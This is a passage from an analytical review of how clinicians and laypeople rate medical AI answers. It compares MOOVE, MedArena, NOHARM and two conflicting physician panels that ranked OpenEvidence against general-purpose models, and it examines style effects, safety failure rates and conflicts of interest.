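Chi and colleagues told the model to write some replies as a friend and others as a therapist. The friend's replies endorsed the user's view more often, yet the laypeople rated the two kinds about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). The trained raters did not score helpfulness, so it isn't clear that they would have preferred the therapist's replies.

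A similar problem affects *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared ratings from five physicians and ten laypeople. Both groups read answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 Reddit questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople rated all three about equally well, but they were judging how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. Both groups could be right, because a less accurate answer can be just as easy to read.

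The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Afolabi and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

Laypeople and clinicians can still reach much the same ranking. Kang and colleagues had 36 parents rank the answers about hypospadias, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the experts', where 1 means an identical order. With only five models, the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.41 to 1.00). The two groups shared only two criteria, how understandable and how actionable the answers were. The parents also judged empathy and whether the answer addressed their concerns, and they saw versions without references. They rated ChatGPT-4o lower than the experts did, with a median score of 2 compared with 3.

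Physicians may also be slightly stricter. In *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, they gave marginally lower scores than non-medical raters. Clinical training probably has more effect on whether raters notice a particular fault than on which model they prefer when one is clearly better.

### Countries

An answer can be good advice in one country and useless in another. Suppose a nurse asks about a patient who has become drowsy after a blow to the head, and the answer recommends an immediate CT scan. A rater at a city hospital would probably approve, but one who knows the nearest scanner is five hours away would also want advice on keeping the patient stable during the journey. Similarly, a rural clinic may not stock a recommended drug.

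The Kenyan study included such conditions in its test. Its questions came from a collection that 145 nurses in three counties wrote about situations in local clinics, and one of the eleven rating scales covered cultural, regional and resource-specific factors. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. On this scale, the Kenyan family physicians rated the doctors' answers 4.33 on average and those of the top model, o3, 4.86. The local raters therefore thought o3's advice suited Kenya well, at least when the prompt named the country.

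Raters from elsewhere might have disagreed, because they could have missed that a recommended drug was unavailable or marked down a sensible local substitute as poor care. The researchers acknowledge that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect appropriate adaptations to limited resources, so even local raters may have undervalued such adaptations. The raters also did not agree closely with each other, although they worked in the same country. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 across the scales and sources of answers, though many scores were near the top of the scale, which tends to lower kappa.

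If a question describes the setting, foreign raters can take it into account, although they may still not know which antibiotic the local guidelines recommend. Raters will probably imagine their own workplace when the setting is left out. Missing context was one of the few things that predicted disagreement in HealthBench, whose physicians have practised in 60 countries, and different assumptions about local care may partly explain this.

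Country also affects the criteria. Zhang and colleagues had raters score the appropriateness of traditional Chinese medicine, including herbal prescriptions, alongside Western treatment. On that scale, their specialised system averaged 4.33 and GPT-4o 3.33. A panel in a country where physicians do not practise traditional Chinese medicine would probably drop the scale, removing one of the specialised system's advantages, and might mark a plan down for including herbs at all.

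Guidelines can have the same effect. In a separate safety check at the Chengdu hospital, one of the eight reviewers used European guidelines, which reserve hormone treatment before hypospadias surgery for certain cases. OpenEvidence had recommended the treatment routinely for a milder form, one of the errors that reviewers graded as severe. A reviewer whose national guidelines allowed wider use would have had less reason to object.

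Brooks and colleagues come closest to a direct test of country, because physicians in different regions ranked answers drawn from the same pool. Physicians in every region ranked the human answers last. GPT-4's average rank was 1.55 among 25 physicians in North America, 1.59 among 13 in Africa and 1.91 among eight in Asia. Meta AI came out slightly ahead of GPT-4 in Europe, but that result came from one physician who ranked the answers to three questions. The Asian result is more interesting, but it rests on about 24 rankings, and Brooks and colleagues did no formal tests because the groups were so small. The questions came from an English-language forum for the general public, and probably few of them depended on local guidelines or drug supplies. Physicians who agree on such questions could still disagree about how to treat a patient in a rural clinic.

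## Do clinicians prefer the answers that are correct and safe?

When clinicians see a difference in safety between two answers, they nearly always choose the safer one. Often they see no difference, and then they may choose based on detail, clarity or formatting. They can also miss errors. Even a panel that represented the profession perfectly would have these problems, so a model that ranks high in clinicians' preferences may still give unsafe answers.

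### The MOOVE study

On MOOVE, the Lausanne platform, clinicians vote between two anonymous answers and also score each one. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, analysed 18,685 votes by the platform's 736 clinicians on 13 models and found that models clinicians often preferred still had substantial rates of harmful or inaccurate answers. *Preferred, Not Safer*, by Elhassan and colleagues, extended the analysis to 26,804 votes and gave figures for individual models.

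The scores run from −2 to +2. A score of −2 means an answer is dangerous or materially misleading, and −1 means it has notable problems, such as omitting a key constraint. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures. The table lists twelve of the models in order of preference, with the percentage of each model's ratings that were failures. An ECG is a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

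| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
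| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| QwenVL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, two and a half times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred model. The two were nearly tied in the votes. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-OSS's lead of 0.09 gives it a 52% chance of winning a comparison between them.

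Across the table, preference and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated. Their correlation is about −0.06, where −1 would mean that failures fell steadily as preference rose. (A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which does not match the table.)

The models did not all answer the same questions, however. The five that interpreted ECG images have the highest rates of accuracy failures, probably because the images were hard to interpret. Among the other seven, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about 0.2, which means little with so few models. The perfect accuracy of the two Llama models also looks doubtful. The confidence interval for one of their average scores extends past the top of the scale, which suggests that the model received very few accuracy ratings. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table to compare the models' safety.

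### Comparing votes with the same clinician's scores

A fairer test compares each vote with the scores the same clinician gave the two answers. Elhassan and colleagues could do this for 5,168 comparisons, although some lacked scores for reasoning and handling of uncertainty.

| Quality | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
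| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When the two harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the safer answer 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time. These results suggest that clinicians rarely prefer an answer they consider less safe, although Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety. The larger problem is that in 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher than the other on any of the four qualities, so something else must have decided the choice.

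To find out what else mattered, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from different sets of features. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of guessing)

This measure is 0 if the features predict votes no better than a coin toss and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. Scores for accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551. Elhassan and colleagues' "surface features" (length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness) gave 0.588. Whether an answer refused to help or referred the patient to more urgent care barely predicted the votes.

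All the features together gave only 0.731, so the two main sets overlap a great deal. Clinicians presumably tended to find the same answers accurate, clear and complete. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raised the figure by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raised it by about 0.18. The surface features' slight lead also depends on how one classifies completeness, since an answer that leaves out an urgent warning is both incomplete and unsafe.

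Elhassan and colleagues propose a ranking that reverses a vote if the clinician gave the losing answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. In these 5,168 comparisons, the rule would reverse about 6% of votes at most. They report that it still changes the order of the models considerably and moves several of the more cautious models up. But the rule leaves ties unchanged, and it cannot correct for an error the clinician missed, because the same person gave both the vote and the scores.

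Clinicians do miss errors. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes research in which they followed incorrect AI recommendations even when the errors were detectable, and made worse decisions than they would have made without AI. They also disagree about which answers are safer. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) reports a kappa of only 0.306 for clinicians' agreement on safety in MOOVE comparisons where all the physicians had chosen the same answer overall, though frequent ties on safety may have lowered that figure.

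### When both answers fail

A vote can produce a winner even when both answers are bad, so it is least informative about safety in fields where the models often fail. Elhassan and colleagues called an answer dangerous if it failed on accuracy or harmlessness. They found that 89.9% of 1,226 answers about ECGs were dangerous, compared with 38.2% of 1,360 in pathology, 3.6% of 2,084 in reproductive health and 0.5% of 218 in endocrinology. None of the 41 answers in general surgery were dangerous, but with so few answers the true rate could be around 7%.

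If nine in ten answers are dangerous and the failures are independent, both answers will be dangerous in 81% of comparisons. A model could therefore rank first on ECG questions without being fit to interpret an ECG.

Some of the difference between fields comes from the questions. Endocrinology questions averaged 16 words, while cardiology questions averaged 56. Harmlessness failures rose from 22.0% on shorter cases to 36.9% on longer ones, but the models referred patients to more urgent care in just over 1% of answers for both groups.

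Long answers also failed on harmlessness more often than short ones (49.7% versus 22.6%), yet the winning answers tended to be longer. Long answers may have failed more often because they were given in harder cases. These rates are higher than any model's in the main table, and the paper does not explain why, so the differences are more informative than the exact percentages.

### What MedArena's voters said they valued

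Only 153 of MedArena's 1,571 votes (9.7%) came with a written reason. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to sort these reasons. About a third concerned depth and detail, a fifth concerned accuracy, and a tenth concerned references or current guidelines. Presentation made up 60% of the reasons given for questions about communicating with patients, and detail made up 75% of those given for questions about paperwork.

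Clinicians may mention detail more often than accuracy without caring about it more, because someone who thinks both answers are correct has no reason to mention accuracy. Both answers may have seemed correct in many comparisons. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians made 1,315 comparisons between DoxGPT and other tools, and in 67% of them they rated the better answer as nearly the same as the other or only a bit better. Doximity ran this survey of its own product, and the physicians knew which tool had written each answer because they entered their questions on each platform.

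Voters may also not realise, or not say, that formatting influenced them. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a style term, s, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α − s))

As before, α and β are the models' strengths. The term s adds up the differences between the two answers in style features such as length and bold text, each multiplied by a weight. A computer estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. A positive weight means that more of a feature helps an answer beat one from an equally strong model.

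Between two equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 65% of the time (weight 0.631, 95% interval 0.297 to 1.008). An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win about 40% of the time (weight −0.399). Preferred answers were longer on average, but length had no clear effect once the other features were included. Its estimated weight was 0.118, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.322, so a moderate effect is still possible. Longer answers may also contain more bold text, so the weight for bold text may include some of the effect of length.

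Adjusting the ratings for style changed the top places in the rankings. It also reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 257 points to 161, which lowers Gemini's expected share of wins from 81% to 72%. More than a third of Claude's deficit therefore seems to come from how it presented its answers. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that style does not significantly affect the rankings, because the adjusted and unadjusted ratings have a correlation of 0.96.

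Adjusting the ranking for style does not make it a measure of correctness. The adjustment removes the benefit of even useful formatting, such as bold text that highlights a dangerous drug interaction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive error still affects the ranking if the voters did not notice it.

### Rating actions instead of answers

The NOHARM benchmark, from a different team also led by someone named Wu, avoids much of this problem because its physicians rated possible actions instead of finished answers. Fluent or well-organised writing could not influence their ratings of an item such as "order a urinalysis".

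To find actions worth rating, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on each case, and merged the 17,278 suggestions into the final list. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. Scores of 7 to 9 mean that a physician should take the action, 1 to 3 that a physician should not, and 4 to 6 that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as a severe error, but only if all three raters agreed that the harm was severe. Otherwise, the harm was classified as moderate.

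The three ratings fell within two points of one another for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. This is a lenient test of agreement, and it excludes the uncertain actions. Still, physicians may find it easier to agree about one action than about a whole answer.

An LLM judge then checks which of the actions appear in a model's answer. It agreed with physicians' own checks about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78). The main score combines two measures:

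F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recommending inappropriate actions lowers an answer's precision, and omitting appropriate ones lowers its recall. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one at each level of severity. An answer that includes only the most important action has a recall of 24/33, or 73%. An answer that includes only the other two has a recall of 9/33, or 27%, although it makes more correct recommendations. If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, their F1 scores are 84% and 43%.

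Four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outscored the best general-purpose models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice did.

These figures measure expert opinion about potential harm, not actual injuries to patients. Many of the specialists worked in academic hospitals, where practice may differ from that in a small clinic. The LLM judge also often counts an action as missing when the answer implies it but doesn't state it.

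### What physicians choose when they are free to choose

The NOHARM team also ran a randomised trial with 101 US generalist physicians recruited through social media and academic mailing lists. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two they could use only conventional resources without AI, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

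When physicians could choose their tools, only some of the tools they used were associated with better plans. The physicians weren't randomly assigned to tools and could use several at once, so the results may reflect differences among the physicians or their cases.

Physicians used OpenEvidence in about 45 of these 202 free-choice responses (22.3%), compared with about 40 (19.8%) for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other external AI tools combined (OpenEvidence, 2026). The company calls this a sign of trust, but as few as 23 physicians could account for all 45 uses, because each physician gave two responses.

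People choose a tool before they see its answer, so habit and easy access probably matter as much as quality. In its *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS reports that its own tool scored higher on NOHARM than its rival OpenEvidence, the most popular tool. AMBOSS's tool came first, with an F1 score of 86.15% and potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools, so the ranking does not show that OpenEvidence is less safe.

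GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own advice. Some physicians may have disagreed with a suggestion or thought it too obvious to write down. Others may have overlooked it, and a panel of physicians who overlook good suggestions would not reward a model for making them.

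### When to report preference and correctness separately

The case for preference votes is that a correct answer can still be of little use. A busy physician may miss the right dose if it appears only in the ninth paragraph. One MedArena voter called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and wanted a brief reply. Clinicians also know what they meant to ask, while a rubric writer has to guess. NOHARM, for example, requires comprehensive advice, and many of the omissions it penalises concern counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues accept that both physicians and models may treat these as outside their role in a consultation.

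Preference may therefore be enough for tasks in which the clinician will check and edit the whole text, such as an appeal letter to an insurer, but not for advice on treatment or diagnosis, where a reader could act on an error without noticing it. For such advice, a ranking should come with separate failure rates for accuracy and harm, broken down by specialty where there are enough answers. Elhassan and colleagues recommend much the same. Their adjusted ranking cannot replace these rates because it does not show how often even the top model fails.

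Separate figures for preference and harmlessness are especially useful when the votes are close. If GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered the same questions, a hospital that chose Gemini would have got answers that clinicians preferred only slightly less often, with 60% fewer harmlessness failures.

However, serious errors are fairly rare, so estimating failure rates takes many answers. Researchers would need about 1,500 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 5%.

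## Why did two blinded physician panels reach opposite rankings?

In the two June 2026 studies, a New York panel of 12 clinicians preferred general-purpose models' answers to doctors' questions over OpenEvidence's, while a national panel of 149 physicians preferred OpenEvidence's. The studies also differed in their questions, model versions, rating criteria and presentation of the answers. The differences in questions and presentation are the best-supported explanations for the opposite rankings. The make-up of the panels may also have contributed, but how much is unclear from these two studies.

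### The New York panel

The New York study began with tests that involved no clinicians. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the hospital system NYU Langone Health, compared two commercial clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general-purpose models scored higher on a test set of 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts.

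The anonymous reviewers' objections to the paper appear in *Nature Medicine*'s *Peer Review File*. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had made HealthBench, as well as the LLM judge that marked the answers and one of the leading models in the test. The reviewer also suspected contamination, meaning that the general-purpose models might have been trained on these public questions. The editor asked for a blinded clinician evaluation, among other changes.

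For the revised paper, which appeared on June 12, 2026, the team tested newer general-purpose models and added a panel of 12 US raters, whom it calls "physicians" in some places and "clinicians" in others. The panel rated answers to 100 queries that staff had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT. Three randomly assigned raters scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, giving 1,800 ratings, or 150 per person. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as an extra comparison.

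| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Every significant difference was between one of the top three systems and one of the bottom three. All 12 raters ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, although their ratings of individual answers agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha 0.10 to 0.20). Both results are possible because each rater scored about 25 answers from each system, which averaged out much of the noise in single ratings.

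OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall score is a simple average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. The team concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, but the raters' comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers and only four of the 20 about factual errors. But it also received 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety information, compared with two to four for each general-purpose model. These counts are rough because the comments were optional and the team sorted them into categories afterwards. Raters flagged harmful content and invented facts at rates that did not differ significantly between the six systems.

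### The national panel

Three days after the New York paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another research group whether they would run a comparison, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* Less than two weeks later, Feng and colleagues posted their preprint. Their main test used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, and they added 187 HealthBench questions as a check.

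The 149 physicians, about 1% of those OpenEvidence had emailed, practised in 36 states. Each saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and judged which was better on five qualities. Two thirds saw only the text of the answers, and the others also saw the citations. The table gives the win differences, in percentage points, for the text-only group.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
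|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence led on all five qualities, but many comparisons were ties. On accuracy, it beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, lost in 14.7%, and tied in about 40%. If only "much better" ratings count as wins, OpenEvidence's margin of wins over losses on accuracy falls to 9.6 percentage points.

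### Comparing the designs

| | New York study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Queries to NYU Langone's internal GPT | Queries to OpenEvidence, plus HealthBench |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, February 2026 | Direct software connection (API), June 2026 |
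| Raters | 12 | 149 |
| Location | One institution, according to Feng and colleagues | 36 states |
| Specialty matching | None reported | Yes |
| Method | Score each answer alone | Compare two answers |
| Answer format | As each system produced it | Uniform |
| Answer length | Not matched | Not matched, but analysed |
| Data collection | NYU team | OpenEvidence, which also paid the raters |

#### The questions

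In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of system that the panel ranked higher. Clinicians may use the two kinds of system for different tasks. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician not involved in the New York study, says that OpenEvidence is good for a simple lookup such as a drug dose, but that a tricky case goes to a general-purpose model.

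The hospital's queries also included writing tasks, such as a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. The blogger galsapir (2026) criticises this example in *what did they actually measure?* because few clinicians would use a reference tool for it. Feng and colleagues excluded translation, documentation and summarising. General-purpose models would probably do better on a question set with many writing tasks, and OpenEvidence on one limited to clinical questions.

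The HealthBench questions are a useful check because they did not come from a company's or a hospital's users. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 14.1 points on these questions, compared with 24.7 on its own users' questions, so its users' questions may have given it an advantage. But the 10.6-point drop could be due to chance, because its 95% interval is roughly −2 to 23 if we treat the two estimates as independent. OpenEvidence still came first on the HealthBench questions, so its users' questions cannot fully explain its win. Feng and colleagues appear to have excluded writing tasks from the HealthBench sample too, so we cannot tell how OpenEvidence would have done on those.

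In the New York study, general-purpose models scored higher than the clinical tools on HealthBench prompts, which LLM judges graded using rubrics. Some of the clinical tools' answers dated from autumn 2025, while the general-purpose models' answers were from February 2026. Questions from the same source can therefore produce opposite rankings when the grading method and model versions change.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* provides better evidence that the type of question matters. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who studied rare diseases, tested ten systems in Chinese. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on short scenarios that stated the clinical question, but first on complete laboratory reports where the system had to find the problem itself. The same automated grader marked both sets, so a change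 of judge cannot explain the difference. However, the rubrics differed, and the reports gave the systems much more information.

Eric Oermann, senior author of the New York study, told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions and that the questions to OpenEvidence were far longer. This would fit the Chinese results, because the prompts with laboratory reports were about seven times as long as the others. But Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 OpenEvidence questions, and none is longer than 30 words. NYU has published only a few sample queries, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets.

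#### Model versions and access

Updates to GPT and Claude cannot explain the whole reversal, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It came first in the New York study, which used a preview version, but lost to OpenEvidence in the national study. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but this is hard to test because it has no public version numbers.

How the researchers obtained OpenEvidence's answers may also have affected the rankings. The NYU team had no API access, so it entered each query on the website by hand. Feng and colleagues used the API because copying from a website can damage the formatting or cut off text. If that happened in the NYU study, it would have lowered OpenEvidence's clarity score in particular.

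One of the journal's reviewers suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The NYU team declined because clinicians encounter each product with its own layout and level of detail. That makes sense for a hospital choosing a product, but readers then have a harder time telling whether raters disliked OpenEvidence's medical advice or its layout. Feng and colleagues put all the answers into the same format, which removed some of the differences the New York raters were judging.

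The NOHARM results suggest that presentation could matter. On that benchmark, which does not score how well an answer reads, OpenEvidence and the other clinical tools made fewer severe errors than the general-purpose models. A tool can therefore give relatively safe advice and still be rated poorly for clarity. But NOHARM also used different questions, so it does not isolate the effect of presentation.

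#### Answer length

Length does not explain OpenEvidence's win in the national study. Its answers were about as long as Gemini's and Claude's, and it led on accuracy whether its answer was the longer of the two (+35.9 points) or the shorter (+17.2 points).

GPT-5.5's last place, however, may owe a lot to the brevity of its answers. It wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its win difference for accuracy in those was −23.2. When its answer was longer, the difference was +2.1, though with a wide interval (−13.7 to 19.1). Its win difference for completeness was −41.4 when its answer was shorter and +29.2 when it was longer. GPT-5.2 came second in New York, but we cannot tell whether length helped it there.

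#### Criteria and rating method

The two panels also judged different qualities. Feng and colleagues' physicians rated source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool built around medical references. The New York raters did not assess citations but rated clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest quality. Showing citations to the national panel raised OpenEvidence's win difference for verifiability from 26.2 to 59.7 points. But OpenEvidence also led on accuracy when physicians could not see the citations, so the choice of qualities does not fully explain the reversal.

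The studies disagree less about correctness than a reader would expect from their headlines. galsapir notes that the systems in New York differed most in clarity and least in correctness. Kendall's W measures how consistently the systems fall into the same order, from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency). It was about 0.29 for clarity and 0.14 for correctness. These comparisons cover only the 74 of 100 questions that all six systems answered. UpToDate alone refused 19.

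Scoring answers one at a time can hide small differences, as it did with Med-PaLM 2. Bologna and colleagues found that changing how raters score answers can erase a model's lead. Differences in how strict the raters were probably don't explain the opposite rankings, because the NYU team's statistical model adjusted for each rater's general strictness. Neither team had raters use both methods on the same answers, so the effect of the method is unknown.

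#### The raters

The difference in panel size, 12 compared with 149, mainly affects precision. If clinicians were evenly split, the chance that 12 independent raters would all favour the general-purpose models would be about 1 in 4,000, so the New York result is unlikely to be an accident of who took part. But if all 12 worked at one institution, they may have shared habits, such as regular use of the hospital's own GPT, and a larger panel from the same place might have given the same result.

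Specialty matching may also have contributed, although specialists and other clinicians have mostly preferred the same source when one was clearly better. Familiarity with OpenEvidence does not fully explain the national result, because physicians without an account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The two studies tested only two combinations of panel and questions. Two explanations fit those results equally well but predict opposite results for the untested combinations, as the table shows.

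| Panel | Questions | If the panel decides the ranking | If the questions decide the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | NYU | General-purpose models win (observed) | General-purpose models win (observed) |
| New York | OpenEvidence | General-purpose models win | OpenEvidence wins |
| National | NYU | OpenEvidence wins | General-purpose models win |
| National | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence wins (observed) | OpenEvidence wins (observed) |

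No one from the New York panel rated the OpenEvidence questions, and no one from the national panel rated NYU's, so neither adding raters to the two original studies nor a statistical adjustment would supply the missing ratings.

A crossed experiment would have both panels rate the same answers to both sets of questions:

1. Researchers collect one answer from each system to every question, in the same week and through the same kind of access. They prepare two copies of each answer, one in its original layout and one in a uniform format.
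2. They recruit one panel from a single hospital and another from across the country, with dozens of people in each.
3. Each rater gets questions from both sets, some within their specialty and some outside it, chosen at random.
4. Chance also decides whether a rater scores answers singly or compares them in pairs, and which layout they see. Everyone uses the same list of qualities.

For single scores, the researchers can count a win when a rater gives one system's answer a higher score than another's. The effect of the panel is then

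panel effect = OpenEvidence's win difference with the national panel − its win difference with the New York panel

with the questions, method and layout balanced between the panels. An effect near zero would mean that the panels did not cause the reversal. If the effect appeared only on NYU's questions, the cause would be a combination of panel and question type. And if it disappeared when both panels worked outside their specialties, specialty matching would be a likely explanation.

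The experiment would need at least 400 comparisons per panel to estimate the panel effect to within about ten points, if OpenEvidence won about 41% of comparisons and lost about 16%, as it did on accuracy in the national study. That is a minimum because verdicts from the same rater or on the same question are not fully independent. Testing combinations of causes would also take more comparisons.

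Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so the New York clinicians could judge the same pairs now. If they also preferred OpenEvidence, the make-up of the panel probably would not explain the reversal. For outside raters to judge the NYU queries, NYU would have to share them, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

### Criticisms and replies

OpenEvidence attacked the New York study in a LinkedIn post, which Kucharski examines in *Benchmark bickering*. The company argued that general-purpose models had already been exposed to the public benchmark questions and answers. It also complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style, citing an answer of its own that lost 20% for lacking a particular email header. Finally, it objected that the NYU team had added the clinician panel only after reviewers criticised the original study.

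The first two complaints are partly valid for the exam and HealthBench results, but they don't apply to the clinician panel. NYU's queries were private, so the models could not have memorised them, and people scored the answers. The third complaint is accurate, but adding better evidence at the reviewers' request is a normal part of peer review. The NYU team told the reviewers that the panel was its primary evidence and HealthBench was supplementary. Kucharski also points out that, the previous summer, OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.

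The company's objections to the panel itself are stronger. It said the NYU team had not clearly explained how it selected the 100 queries. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The team published its rubric and some sample questions, but readers cannot check whether the raters were right without the full set of queries and answers. Even so, Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, neither of whom took part in the study, told Spichak that the clinician ratings were the study's most compelling part. Ghassemi added that general-purpose models may have benefited from being more fluent and conversational.

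Zhao and colleagues cite a response in *Nature Medicine* by Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*, and describe its objection as being about the limited scope of the benchmarks. That is a reason to narrow the study's conclusion to the tasks it tested. The NYU team had already partly done this after a reviewer complained about overgeneralisation, adding "for particular tasks" to its claim about the advantages of general-purpose models.

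OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said that the authors had asked for API access to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's and institution's rules.

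The team had begun to query OpenEvidence by September 2025 and first submitted the paper on December 1, but the date of the alleged request for access is not public, so the known dates do not settle the matter. Even if true, the allegation would not show that the blinded raters scored dishonestly. But an interest in the outcome could have affected the choice of questions or criteria, which is why the unpublished queries matter.

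Feng and colleagues' study has a more obvious conflict of interest. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians and paid those who completed the survey. It sent the first emails on June 16, one day after it approached the researchers, if Palmer's date is right. That would have left them little time to change the plan.

The researchers were not affiliated with the company and controlled the analysis. They specified it in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which. Because the data are public, others can check the statistics and read the answers. These safeguards make a biased analysis unlikely, but the choice of questions and who accepted the invitation could still have biased the results. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

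They suggest several reasons for the conflict with the New York results, including the questions, the raters, the lack of specialty matching and the scoring of single answers. They also accept that tuning the prompts to each general-purpose model might have improved its answers. Both teams used fixed settings and allowed the general-purpose models to search the web, so those choices probably didn't cause the reversal.

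### What companies gain from running a panel

A favourable ranking is valuable advertising. Palmer reports a valuation of $12 billion for OpenEvidence and nearly $4 billion for its rival Doximity, and the two are in court over alleged trade-secret theft and other claims. Both quickly publicised results from the NOHARM study. Doximity promoted its higher score, and OpenEvidence promoted its popularity with the physicians in the trial.

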